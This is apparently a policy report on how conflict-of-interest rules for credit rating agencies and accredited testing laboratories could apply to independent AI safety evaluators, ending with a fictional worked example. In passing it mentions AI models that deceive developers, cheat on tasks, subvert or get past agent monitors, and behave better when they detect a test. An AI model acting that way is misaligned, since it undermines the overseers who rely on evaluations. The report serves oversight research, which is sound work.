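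Competition doesn't necessarily make ratings more reliable. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default as Fitch, the third large agency, grew. More AI evaluators would give the public more choice of whom to believe, but would also make it easier for a lab to find a lenient one.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model and concludes that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than investor payment or government-sponsored ratings would. It points out that even in the mortgage market of 2008 and 2009, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the ranking of the securities, but people who bought AAA securities thought they were buying something very safe, not just safer than the alternatives. An AI evaluator could likewise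 rank five models correctly and still badly understate the risk of all five.

### The 10% limit

The main American rule on these conflicts is Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As published by the SEC (2016), the rule allows some conflicts, including payment by issuers and the sale of other services to issuers the agency rates, if the agency discloses and manages them. It prohibits eight others.

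The first prohibition bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year. The SEC (2021) counts everything the client bought, including services unrelated to ratings. Under an equivalent rule, an evaluator that got a tenth of its net revenue from selling monitoring software to a lab could not assess that lab, even for free.

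The rule would be hard to apply unchanged because there are so few labs. Suppose five labs each pay an evaluator $1 million. To keep each lab below 10% of its income, the evaluator needs a total of more than $10 million, so over half must come from elsewhere. An evaluator paid only by labs would need at least eleven of them, all paying about the same. An evaluator could also meet the limit by selling an agent product to hundreds of ordinary companies, so a rule meant to reduce commercial pressure could encourage evaluators to sell more products.

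The SEC has dealt with a similar shortage of customers. Kroll and Morningstar started out rating commercial mortgage securities, which only a few firms arranged. The SEC gave both agencies temporary exemptions from the limit and extended each one twice while they looked for other business. But in March 2026 it refused an exemption to Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, after an insurance company asked for an unusually large number of ratings near the end of the year (SEC, 2026). Egan-Jones already had a varied business and had been subject to the rule since 2007. Its ratings in this market usually went only to the client, whereas Kroll and Morningstar had published theirs and other agencies had often rated the same deals. Egan-Jones publicly criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

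The SEC's reasons suggest that an AI evaluator could reasonably get more than 10% of its revenue from one client for two or three years if it published its reports and a second evaluator examined the same model. It should count free computing credits as revenue at their market price, though access to unreleased models is harder to value.

Someone outside the evaluator would also have to check the figures. Egan-Jones knew by August 2017 that one client might exceed the limit, and by December that client had supplied 13.9% of its revenue. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), the agency then recorded a $538,000 liability for "excess revenue refundable", exactly enough to cancel the excess on paper. The SEC found no proper basis for the entry. Egan-Jones settled the charges in the order without admitting or denying the findings.

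### Owners and advice

Rule 17g-5 bars an agency from rating a company that is associated with it, such as an owner that controls it. The agency also can't own shares in a company it rates. The analysts who work on the rating and the people who approve it can't own shares in the company or be one of its directors. An AI version of this rule would affect Gray Swan, whose co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. If he still has both roles, Gray Swan would have to exclude him from producing or approving its scores for OpenAI's models in order to keep scoring them.

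The American rule would not affect Goodfire's work at OpenAI, because Anthropic, not OpenAI, owns shares in Goodfire. Credit rules do little to address stakes held by competitors, perhaps because a bond issuer gains little when another issuer gets a bad rating. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 has the same gap, which matters more when a handful of labs compete for the same customers.

The ban on advice would affect evaluators much more. An agency can't rate a company or security after advising the issuer on its legal structure, assets, debts or activities. This stops an agency from rating a security it designed. Under an equivalent ban, Apollo couldn't assess the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex after helping to fix it.

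A complete ban on advice from AI safety evaluators would be a mistake. Bond investors lose little when a rating agency withholds its suggestions, but the public might lose a lot if an AI evaluator did the same. A better rule would let evaluators give advice but require someone else to assess the result. The rule should be strictest when an evaluator advises buying its own product.

### Keeping analysts away from sales

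Under Rule 17g-5, nobody who helps determine a rating or approves the methods behind it may negotiate fees, take part in sales or marketing, or be influenced by sales considerations. A separate rule forbids an agency from making a rating conditional on the purchase of another product. AI evaluators could adopt the second rule at no cost, but the first would be harder for a small company to follow.

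The 2022 order against Egan-Jones shows why the SEC insists on keeping ratings separate from sales. In July 2019 a client complained about a late rating and threatened to take its business elsewhere. Sean Egan, who owned the agency and ran its ratings group, called the client and promised the rating that day. An analyst on the rating committee abstained because she lacked information she considered essential. The agency replaced her, Egan took over as chair, and four minutes later Egan and the replacement approved a rating of BBB+. The client wanted a higher one. Egan then had an analyst develop a new rating tool, and a new committee that included Egan raised the rating to A-. The analyst presenting the case had again recommended BBB+, and the client had sent nothing substantive to support an increase.

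Large agencies have broken the rule too. In a 2022 case against S&P, the SEC found that sales staff had emailed analysts through the compliance department, as company procedures required. Some of the emails still contained commercial arguments, and they were so numerous and their demands so urgent that the SEC treated the sales staff as participants in the rating. Morningstar paid a penalty under the same rule, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An evaluator that puts its product team in a separate department should therefore also check what the product and evaluation teams send each other.

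For an evaluator, internal separation would mean that whoever signs a report on a lab doesn't sell to that lab, negotiate contracts with it or earn a bonus from product sales. Apollo says its product arm is separate from its research teams, so it may already do much of this. Andon had about ten people in 2025, so its founders probably handled both sales and evaluations. The SEC can exempt small agencies from the sales rule, but an exemption for small evaluators would cover much of the field. A small evaluator could instead ask an outside researcher to approve any report on a lab that is also a customer.

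Apollo's case for selling products is partly that researchers learn from customers, which strict separation would prevent. The SEC's rule is aimed at selling, though, and researchers could still study customers' failures if they did not know which customer was about to renew a contract.

### Sharing information with rival raters

The SEC also tried to make ratings shopping less effective. The agency that a bank hires to rate a mortgage security or similar product must list the deal on a password-protected website. The bank must promise to give other registered agencies the same information it gives the hired agency, at the same time. Those agencies can then publish their own ratings, which might embarrass a hired agency that had been too generous. To discourage agencies from looking at deals without rating them, the SEC requires an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate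 at least 10% of them.

Chapman, a law firm, explains that the rule grew out of concern about ratings shopping and the conflict of interest when the bank arranging a deal pays for its rating. The agency it hires can't rate the deal until the bank promises in writing to give rival agencies the same access. The bank usually agrees because many investors won't buy an unrated security. An AI evaluator doesn't have this leverage. If METR refused to start an evaluation until OpenAI promised a rival evaluator the same access, OpenAI could release the model without METR.

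A rating agency mostly needs documents and data about loans, while an embedded evaluator needs unreleased models, training records, computing power and employees' time. Much of that is too sensitive to share widely. A lab could more easily let one other evaluator, with no competing product, repeat a few of the most important tests. The first evaluator could ask for this in its contract and report it if the lab refused.

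### When an analyst leaves for a rated company

An analyst who hopes to work for a company has a reason to rate it generously. American law doesn't ban such moves, but since 2010 it has required the agency to go back and check. If somebody who worked on a rating leaves for the rated company, or for the bank that arranged the deal, the agency must review the rating work that person did for the new employer in the year before the latest action on the rating. This is the look-back review. (The look-back periods in disclosure rules are different, since they cover a person's earlier jobs.)

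If a credit rating agency finds that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, Rule 17g-8 requires it to decide promptly whether to revise the rating. It must publish the new rating or confirm the old one, and explain the conflict and its effect on the rating. If it hasn't done so within 15 days of the discovery, it must place the rating on watch and explain why.

AI evaluators could copy most of this almost unchanged. If the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic joins the company, METR could ask a colleague who did not work on the November assessment to reread the notes and drafts, and publish a short statement. The review might take a few days. Evaluators would know that somebody would check their work if they left for the lab.

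When a review finds a problem, an AI evaluation can be harder to correct than a credit rating. A rating agency can change A- to BBB+ using the documents it already has. An evaluator's report may contain twenty separate judgements, and the evaluator may no longer have access to the model or be allowed to keep the evidence. Contracts with labs should therefore let evaluators keep their working papers for at least a year and publish corrections without new permission. The American review covers only people who leave for a rated company, so it would not address former lab employees who become evaluators.

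### The European rules

The EU has regulated rating agencies since 2009 and tightened its rules in 2013. On ownership it is more specific than the US:

- An agency can't rate a company that owns 10% or more of the agency. It also can't rate one in which a 10% shareholder of the agency owns 10% or more.
- An investor with 5% or more of one agency can't own 5% or more of another, although there is an exception for diversified funds.
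- An agency must publish the names of rated clients that supply more than 5% of its annual revenue.

The third rule would be especially useful for AI because readers would learn whether any lab is a large customer for Apollo's Watcher or Goodfire's platform. The second would affect venture funds that invest in several evaluators. Few investors specialise in AI safety, so this rule might leave some evaluators short of money. Disclosing shared investors seems enough for now.

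EU rules also bar agencies from advising the companies they rate on their structure, assets, debts or activities. Agencies may sell ancillary services, such as market forecasts and general data analysis, if these create no conflict with their ratings, but the final rating report must list any that the rated company bought. Monitoring software is hard to classify because a general tool that a lab runs itself looks like data analysis, while one that the evaluator's engineers adapt to the lab's agents looks more like advice. In either case, the evaluator could easily list in its reports what the lab bought from it.

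The EU also requires agencies to rotate their staff. A lead analyst can work on the same company for at most four years, other analysts for five and the people who approve ratings for seven. Each must then stop working on that company for two years. The European Commission also wanted rotation of the agencies themselves, but the final law requires this only for re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securities. An agency can rate new re-securitisations based on the same originator's assets for up to four years, and small agencies are exempt from this limit.

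Some evidence supports rotation. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The pattern was stronger among companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it.

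AI evaluation organisations should probably rotate their staff before labs are required to change organisations. An organisation can take months to understand how a lab trains and monitors its models, and few others could replace it. Compulsory changes would also give a lab an acceptable reason to drop an organisation that had become too well informed. Changing the lead evaluator after two or three assessments of the same lab would keep most of the knowledge and make close friendships with lab staff less of a problem.

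### Whether the rules have worked

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' legal liability and the SEC's power over them. In a 2015 study of corporate bonds, the economists Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the act, ratings were lower, false warnings were more common, and downgrades were less informative to investors. They found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic. A law that punished AI evaluators only for missing dangers could likewise lead them to exaggerate risks, and an evaluator that sold monitoring software would also have a sales incentive to do so.

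Rating agencies also continued to profit from giving higher ratings. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved their ratings of American local government bonds to a new scale, which raised many ratings although the borrowers were no safer. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* found that the agencies' clients could then borrow more cheaply, and that the agencies earned larger fees and gained market share. The agencies had announced the change openly, so disclosure did not remove the reward for higher ratings.

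The SEC does catch violations. It examines every registered agency each year and publishes a summary, most recently in April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. Carrier Management reported that the SEC's 2013 examinations found four smaller agencies that had not properly separated analysts from business staff. But an agency can break the rules again after being sanctioned. Egan-Jones was already under a 2013 order to stop violating the conflict rules when it committed the violations described in the 2022 order. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that investigators were again looking into commercial influence on its ratings. In August 2026, the SEC declined to register the agency for two more classes of ratings, according to Egan-Jones (2026).

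These cases show how much the rules depend on an examiner who can read internal emails and accounts, but not how common violations are, since nobody knows how many the SEC misses. If the SEC finds that a violation affected a rating, it must suspend or revoke the agency's registration. AI evaluators have no equivalent examiner, so even if one copied Rule 17g-5 word for word, readers would still have to trust that it followed the rule. The evaluator could pay an accounting firm to check its revenue shares and its separation of sales from evaluation once a year, but it would be choosing its own auditor.

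Evaluators could at least copy the signed statement that accompanies each credit rating. Under Rule 17g-7, the agency must disclose who paid for the rating and whether that client also bought other services in the last financial year. The person responsible certifies that no other business activity influenced the result. The agency must also name the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong. If an evaluator tested a model for deception, one such assumption might be that the model did not detect that it was being tested. Since AI evaluations rarely end in a single grade, the list would help readers see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

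### The board that would have assigned raters

In May 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to stop issuers from choosing which agency gave a new mortgage security or similar product its first rating. A board made up mostly of investors would have assigned the agency instead, either at random or by giving more work to agencies with better records. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from any agency.

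Congress dropped the board from the final act and told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012. Its staff recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013, but the SEC never set up an assignment system. Opponents had argued that guaranteed work would make agencies lazy, that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that the board would struggle to judge agencies' accuracy. Supporters could answer that agencies already had little reason to be accurate if issuers could hire another agency.

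The proposal resembles the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants for AI, and it would directly address an evaluator's fear of losing a customer. It would not stop an evaluator from hoping to sell the lab a product later, so the board would need to exclude evaluators with large contracts. That might leave only one or two candidates for some assessments, because an expert in biological weapons can't easily replace an expert in deceptive agents.

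Judging evaluators' past accuracy would be even harder. A credit rating agency rates thousands of bonds, and each one either defaults or doesn't, so a board could compare agencies' records after a few years. AI evaluators produce only a handful of reports a year, many about disasters expected to be too rare to count. The board could more realistically judge evaluators on smaller predictions, such as how often a model will cheat once customers start using it.

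A lab could also refuse the assigned evaluator. An issuer that refused an assigned rater would have had trouble selling its securities, but a lab can usually sell a model without any outside assessment. Until the law guarantees evaluators access, a board would depend on the cooperation of the labs it is meant to constrain.

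## Applying the safeguards used for testing laboratories

American workplace rules let employers use certain kinds of equipment only if an outside laboratory has tested and certified it. Manufacturers that want to sell to those employers must therefore let a laboratory examine their products, a pressure AI developers don't yet face. Product testing, unlike credit rating, also has a long-established way to check that assessors are competent as well as honest. Through accreditation, an authorised body formally recognises that a laboratory or inspector is both.

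Three of the international standards that accreditors use matter most here. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, which measure things. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine something and judge whether it meets requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers, which vouch for a product and often rely on other people's tests. A benchmark score resembles a laboratory measurement, while METR's conclusion that an AI company's risk is low is closer to an inspection body's judgment.

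### Impartiality in laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 (current edition 2017) makes a laboratory responsible for its own impartiality and forbids it to let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work, but does not ban side businesses. The laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, contracts, marketing and staff, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one.

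This leaves accreditors a lot to decide. In 2022 a committee of Italy's accreditor published its views on 40 situations, several of which have close parallels among AI evaluators. The middle column of the table below summarises the committee's recommendations (ACCREDIA, 2022).

| Situation | Recommendation | Parallel in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's owner also sells or repairs the kind of instrument it calibrates | Acceptable with separate staff, traceable data and a risk analysis | Apollo tests labs' monitors and sells its own |
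| A few customers supply much of the income | Acceptable with a risk analysis | Andon's main customers are AI labs |
| The corporate structure changed but the risk analysis did not | Not acceptable | An evaluator becomes a company and keeps its old conflict policy |
| The laboratory only does testing, so it skips the risk analysis | Not acceptable | An evaluator with no product assumes it has no conflict |
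| The laboratory tests with the customer's equipment | Not acceptable | An embedded evaluator relies on the lab's own tools |
| The laboratory adjusts an instrument and reports only the result afterwards | Not acceptable | An evaluator helps to fix a monitor and publishes only the improved score |

The committee was fairly lenient about laboratories' funding sources but strict with laboratories that had not considered them. This approach suits AI evaluation, where nearly everyone has some secondary interest.

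The rule on equipment would be the hardest to adopt. Labs won't let unreleased models leave their systems, so embedded evaluators often have to work on the lab's computers. The standard is a little more flexible than the committee, since it permits outside equipment that meets its requirements. An evaluator could bring its own scoring software and check the lab's logging tools by running a few tasks whose results it already knows.

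### Inspection bodies: type A and type non-A

Until March 2026, ISO/IEC 17020 divided inspection bodies into three types. Type A was independent of everyone involved with the inspected item. Type B belonged to an organisation that made or used such items and inspected only for that organisation. Type C could have similar ties but also inspected for outsiders. The new edition merges B and C into "type non-A", which ISO (2026) says is meant to reduce ambiguity. The Irish accreditor INAB says bodies accredited under the old edition have until March 2029 to switch.

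According to the *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditor, neither a type A body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects or "similar competitive items". The body also can't be part of a legal entity that does any of this, or have ties to one through owners, directors or contracts that would let that entity influence an inspection. Putting a product in a separate department therefore doesn't make a company type A. Moving the product to a sister company helps only if the shared owners have no influence over inspections.

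A type non-A body must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities. The same person can't design or maintain an item and also inspect it, unless the inspection scheme's rules allow this and it doesn't compromise the results. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), the British edition, states that the impartiality requirements apply equally to type A and type non-A bodies.

Both types allow clients to pay the inspector. A type A inspector can earn its whole income from the companies whose boilers it inspects, as long as nobody pays its staff in a way that influences the results. Readers would know that an AI evaluator with type A status has no competing product, but the evaluator could still fear losing a customer.

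### Which type Andon, Apollo and METR would be

One organisation can be type A for some inspections and non-A for others, depending on what it is inspecting. Almost every evaluator uses AI models to write code, so reading the word "use" literally would leave almost no type A evaluators. It makes more sense to ask whether the evaluator's use gives it a stake in the result.

Andon Labs would be a non-A body, because its own businesses run on the kind of model it tests. When it tests models on its platform, Pion, it is partly inspecting its own product. A non-A body could do this if different people built the platform and judged the results, but that would be difficult for a company as small as Andon was in 2025.

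When Apollo Research attacks a lab's system for monitoring agents, it is non-A, because its own monitor, Watcher, is plainly a similar competitive item. When it tests whether a model deceives people, the item is the model. Apollo doesn't make models and Watcher doesn't compete with them, so Apollo could plausibly be type A for that work if the lab couldn't influence it through a large Watcher contract. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would include both kinds of work. Three of the pilot's four claims concern what training encouraged and how models behave, but the fourth is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, which is partly a judgement about monitoring. Apollo could label its conclusion on the fourth claim as non-A and have someone without a rival product review it.

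METR would probably be type A, since it has no product and no lab owns it, but its contracts weaken its case. An accreditor would have to decide whether OpenAI's right to block some of the conclusions in METR's June report let OpenAI influence the outcome or only protected its secrets. Inspection bodies routinely keep clients' information confidential, so it is reasonable to read the right as protecting secrets, but they also usually report to somebody who can see the full result. METR's October agreement with Anthropic would be easier to defend because it allowed METR to share its main conclusions and disclose redactions.

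These classifications could change quickly. Under NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026), the accreditor confirms a body's type during its assessment and can amend the type if the body's arrangements change. The body must notify the accreditor and show that it meets the criteria for the new type. If Apollo had held accreditation for inspecting monitors, it would have had to do this around the launch of Watcher in February.

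### The ban on consulting for clients

ISO/IEC 17065 is stricter about side businesses because a certifier puts its name on the product. *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (JSM, 2020), from Malaysia's accreditor, quotes the main clause, which bars a certifier from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies, and from offering consultancy. The ban also covers the rest of the certifier's legal entity and any organisation it controls. The 2012 edition was still under revision this autumn, with a draft open for comment until 28 October, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body.

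Consultancy here means only taking part in the design, manufacture, installation, maintenance or distribution of a product that the certifier certifies or will certify. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditors, confirmed in *Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) that a certifier may advise a client in a field where it doesn't certify, after weighing the risk to its impartiality.

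European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) covers 16 side activities. It treats developing products in the accredited field as unacceptable, even when the certifier does it for a company that isn't a client, because the certifier would be competing with its clients. By this standard, Apollo could not certify agent monitors while selling one, no matter who bought it.

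The guidance is less strict about finding faults. An assessor may analyse why a client's product failed, provided that it stops at the diagnosis and its technicians commit to not recommending a solution. Under this rule, Apollo could have told OpenAI which attacks got past the automatic review in Codex, but could not have helped to fix it. This limit works for certificates, but for AI safety it has the same drawback as the ban on advice by credit rating agencies. If the evaluator does help, the Italian rule on adjusted instruments is a good substitute, because publishing the scores from before and after the fix lets readers see what the evaluator changed.

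A certifier may also do internal audits for a company that isn't its client, but must then wait at least two years before certifying that company. A two-year wait after private work for a lab would be too long for AI evaluators, because the lab might release several generations of models in that time and few other evaluators could take over.

### The American rule on independence

US workplace rules used to name particular laboratories, including Underwriters Laboratories, as acceptable testers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) replaced these names with a definition of a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" in *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988). Any organisation that meets the definition can apply for recognition.

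The rule, 29 CFR 1910.7, requires the laboratory to be "completely independent" of the makers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. Under eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, recognition lasts five years. OSHA reviews a new applicant's sites where necessary, publishes a preliminary finding and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. No AI evaluator goes through a similar comment period, which would let a critic such as Bak-Coleman record objections publicly before the evaluator started work.

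OSHA's requirement that testing laboratories be "completely independent" turned out to be negotiable. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) describes a Massachusetts laboratory that the testing group Bureau Veritas acquired in 2005. By 2012 the investment company Wendel owned about 51% of Bureau Veritas and about 6% of Legrand, which makes electrical products. OSHA's policy presumed that a laboratory was under undue pressure if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, held more than 2% of it. Curtis-Straus argued, among other things, that there was no reason to think the companies' shared directors would mount a "complex international conspiracy" to compromise it.

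OSHA made a negative finding in 2010, partly because it lacked the resources to monitor everything Wendel owned or might buy. It issued a preliminary refusal in 2011, but renewed the laboratory's recognition, with conditions, in April 2014. The original recognition was due to end in May 2005, but a laboratory that applies for renewal on time keeps its status until OSHA decides. Curtis-Straus therefore stayed recognized for almost nine years past that date without a final decision.

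Some AI evaluators would trigger the 2% test. Goodfire would do so if Anthropic owned more than 2% of the company. The policy also covered laboratories in which a senior person was a director of a manufacturer, which might apply to Gray Swan, whose co-founder sits on the OpenAI board. The test comes from OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999), an archived directive with a notice warning that it may no longer represent OSHA's policy.

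Two parts of OSHA's approach are still worth copying. OSHA conceded that it could not investigate every laboratory's finances in depth, so it required each laboratory to prove its independence with "clear and convincing evidence". It also considered conditions inappropriate if it could not audit them effectively. An AI evaluator's promise to keep its sales staff away from its researchers would fail that audit requirement unless an outsider could inspect the arrangement.

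### The checks behind the rules

Accreditors review paperwork, but their assessors also watch staff carry out real tests and inspections, a practice called witnessing. Inspection bodies must also observe their own inspectors at work, unless they have enough other evidence that an inspector is still competent. In AI evaluation, an accreditor could watch an evaluator's staff read agents' logs and decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

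Laboratories must also compare their results with each other's where they can. In a typical comparison, an organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories and gives each one a score:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

Here \(x\) is the laboratory's result, \(X\) is the accepted value and \(\sigma\) is the spread the organiser considers normal. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, while a score below −3 or above 3 calls for action.

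Suppose an organiser gave several AI evaluators the same 1,000 agent logs, after a panel had agreed that the agents cheated in 8% of them. If the normal spread were 0.6 percentage points and one evaluator reported 10.4%, its score would be 4. (These numbers are invented.) The evaluator might have a monitor to sell or an unusually broad definition of cheating, but either way it would have to explain the difference. The comparison would be easy to run because nobody needs access to an unreleased model. It wouldn't show whether an evaluator had chosen convenient tests, and evaluators might take more care with logs they knew were part of a comparison. The colleges in the Gujarat trial avoided that problem by re-measuring the auditors' ordinary work.

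Accreditors make regular surveillance visits after granting accreditation, and INAB makes them every year. When an inspection body finds that its work broke the rules, the new ISO/IEC 17020 requires it to consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, tell the client and recall the work. An accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation, and OSHA can revoke recognition. This threat works because customers who need an accredited result will go elsewhere. An AI evaluator that lost a similar status today could keep selling the same reports.

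Accreditation creates a similar payment conflict, because testing laboratories usually pay the bodies that assess them. OSHA charges fees meant to cover the full cost of its reviews and audits. The EU limits shopping for a lenient accreditor by having each member state appoint a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit. A future AI scheme would need a similar rule, because otherwise evaluators could choose their accreditor as freely as AI labs now choose their evaluator.

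### How Underwriters Laboratories divided itself

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, with support from fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical products were fire hazards. For more than a century the non-profit did safety research, wrote standards and charged manufacturers for testing products against them. An organisation that does all three can write standards that require more of the tests it sells.

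Underwriters Laboratories (UL) separated its research, standards and testing work in stages. In 2012 it moved commercial testing into a for-profit subsidiary. Since 2022 there have been three separately named organisations: two non-profits, UL Research Institutes and UL Standards & Engagement, and the testing company, UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Solutions also sells software and advice, so the separation did not produce a company that only does testing.

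The separation is also incomplete because UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards, sold the shares in that listing and kept majority control of the testing company, so it still gains when that company does well. The more important safeguards here are that committees including manufacturers, users and regulators approve the standards, and that rival laboratories can test against them.

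AI evaluators have barely started to adopt the safeguards used for testing laboratories. Andon designs Vending-Bench, runs it, publishes the ranking and sells a platform for the kind of businesses it simulates. If a non-profit maintained the benchmark and any competent organisation could run it, Andon's sale of the platform would matter much less to someone reading the scores. Apollo has separated its product arm from its research teams, but both belong to the same company and have the same shareholders.

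### How PIP deceived its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Many of the implants contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under EU law. The certifier had no competing product and wasn't part of the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland, the certifier for the French breast implant maker PIP, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel and prepare records that showed the approved one. Its job was mainly to check PIP's design file and procedures. It never tested the implants or examined the business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after reports that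 unusually many implants were rupturing. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

Courts spent years considering whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

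The EU changed the rules without waiting for those judgments. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The regulation that has applied since 2021 requires certifiers to carry out these audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. National authorities and the Commission also jointly assess the certifiers.

An honest, independent evaluator inside an AI lab could be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. The lab knows when the evaluator is coming, supplies the models and records, and often decides whom the evaluator can talk to. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. The best current practice corresponds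 to the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them.

Evaluators could still make unannounced inspections. They could pick days at random and ask that same morning for the monitoring records from those days. American testing laboratories have to inspect products coming off the production line. An AI evaluator could similarly buy an ordinary account after release and repeat a few of its tests to check whether customers got the model it had approved. The model itself may behave better when it detects a test, a difficulty PIP's inspectors never had.

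### What AI evaluation lacks

An accredited laboratory usually has a published method and a sample whose true value is known. AI evaluators have few such methods or samples. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an international agreement on method. The network's members are nine countries and the EU. The document advises outside evaluators on how to select, run and debug existing automated tests.

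The network's guidance leaves out tests of agents, adversarial tests of safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. These make up most of the work of Andon, Apollo and METR. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to more specialised guidance, including a protocol from METR. But an accreditor needs to know which method counts as correct, and the field has several candidates and hasn't yet settled on one.

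Known samples would be easier to produce. Researchers could train small models to cheat or deceive at a known rate, then see which evaluators measured that rate accurately. Evaluators would need new models regularly, because a model that everyone had studied would no longer be a useful test.

The lack of agreed methods is a bigger obstacle to accreditation as a laboratory than as an inspection body. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, allows inspectors to use professional judgement when the requirements are general, and METR's risk assessments fit that description quite well. The standard is already used in one digital field: organisations that assess defence contractors' cybersecurity under a US certification programme must meet it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), from the American accreditor ANAB.

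Some accreditation related to AI already exists. Singapore has an accreditation scheme for testers of generative AI applications, though an application such as a bank's chatbot is much easier to test than an unreleased frontier model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Those certifiers check whether a company has sensible procedures for AI, which is roughly what TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP. ISO/IEC 42007 will guide the design of assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, but it was still in development in July, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026). California has until January 2028 to start certifying verification organisations. None of these yet provides an accredited judgement on whether a frontier model deceives its developers.

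Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up its own accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different tiers and specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors, would supervise the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI labs and auditors.

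Staff of Apollo, METR, Transluce and UL Solutions contributed to the proposal, so some likely candidates for accreditation helped design it. Government approval of the standards would reduce that problem. It would be worse if the programme started with whatever tests its founders already run, because a newcomer with a better method of catching deception might then fail accreditation for not using the approved one.

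## Choosing safeguards for one evaluator: a worked example

Tarnbridge is a fictional evaluator, and all the figures for it and its customers are made up. Last year it had $10 million of revenue: $4.5 million from its main product, a tool that monitors customers' AI agents, $3.0 million from evaluation fees and $2.5 million from grants. Three labs paid all the evaluation fees. Lab A paid $1.2 million, Lab B $1.0 million and Lab C $0.8 million. Lab A also paid $0.6 million for the monitoring tool. One of Tarnbridge's investors owns shares in Lab B.

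Lab A now offers Tarnbridge $400,000 to assess a monitoring system that Lab A built. Lab A runs this system on its own agents, with Tarnbridge's tool as a second check, and includes a version of it in the coding agent it sells. Assessments like this will probably become common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators inside labs examine whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether anybody follows up on the flags. Building monitors makes Tarnbridge well qualified for this work, but also creates its most serious conflict of interest.

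### Applying the tests

Tarnbridge has a reason to be lenient, since Lab A pays it $1.8 million a year and controls its access. It also has a reason to be harsh, since its tool competes with the system it would be assessing. Suppose a damning report persuaded Tarnbridge's other tool customers, who paid $3.9 million last year, to spend 10% more, or $390,000. Tarnbridge would still lose money on average if the report raised the chance of losing all of Lab A's business by more than about 22 percentage points (0.39 ÷ 1.8). Nobody outside Lab A knows that chance, so a reader can't predict which way Tarnbridge would lean. Tarnbridge's past work doesn't help either, because it has never assessed a rival's monitor.

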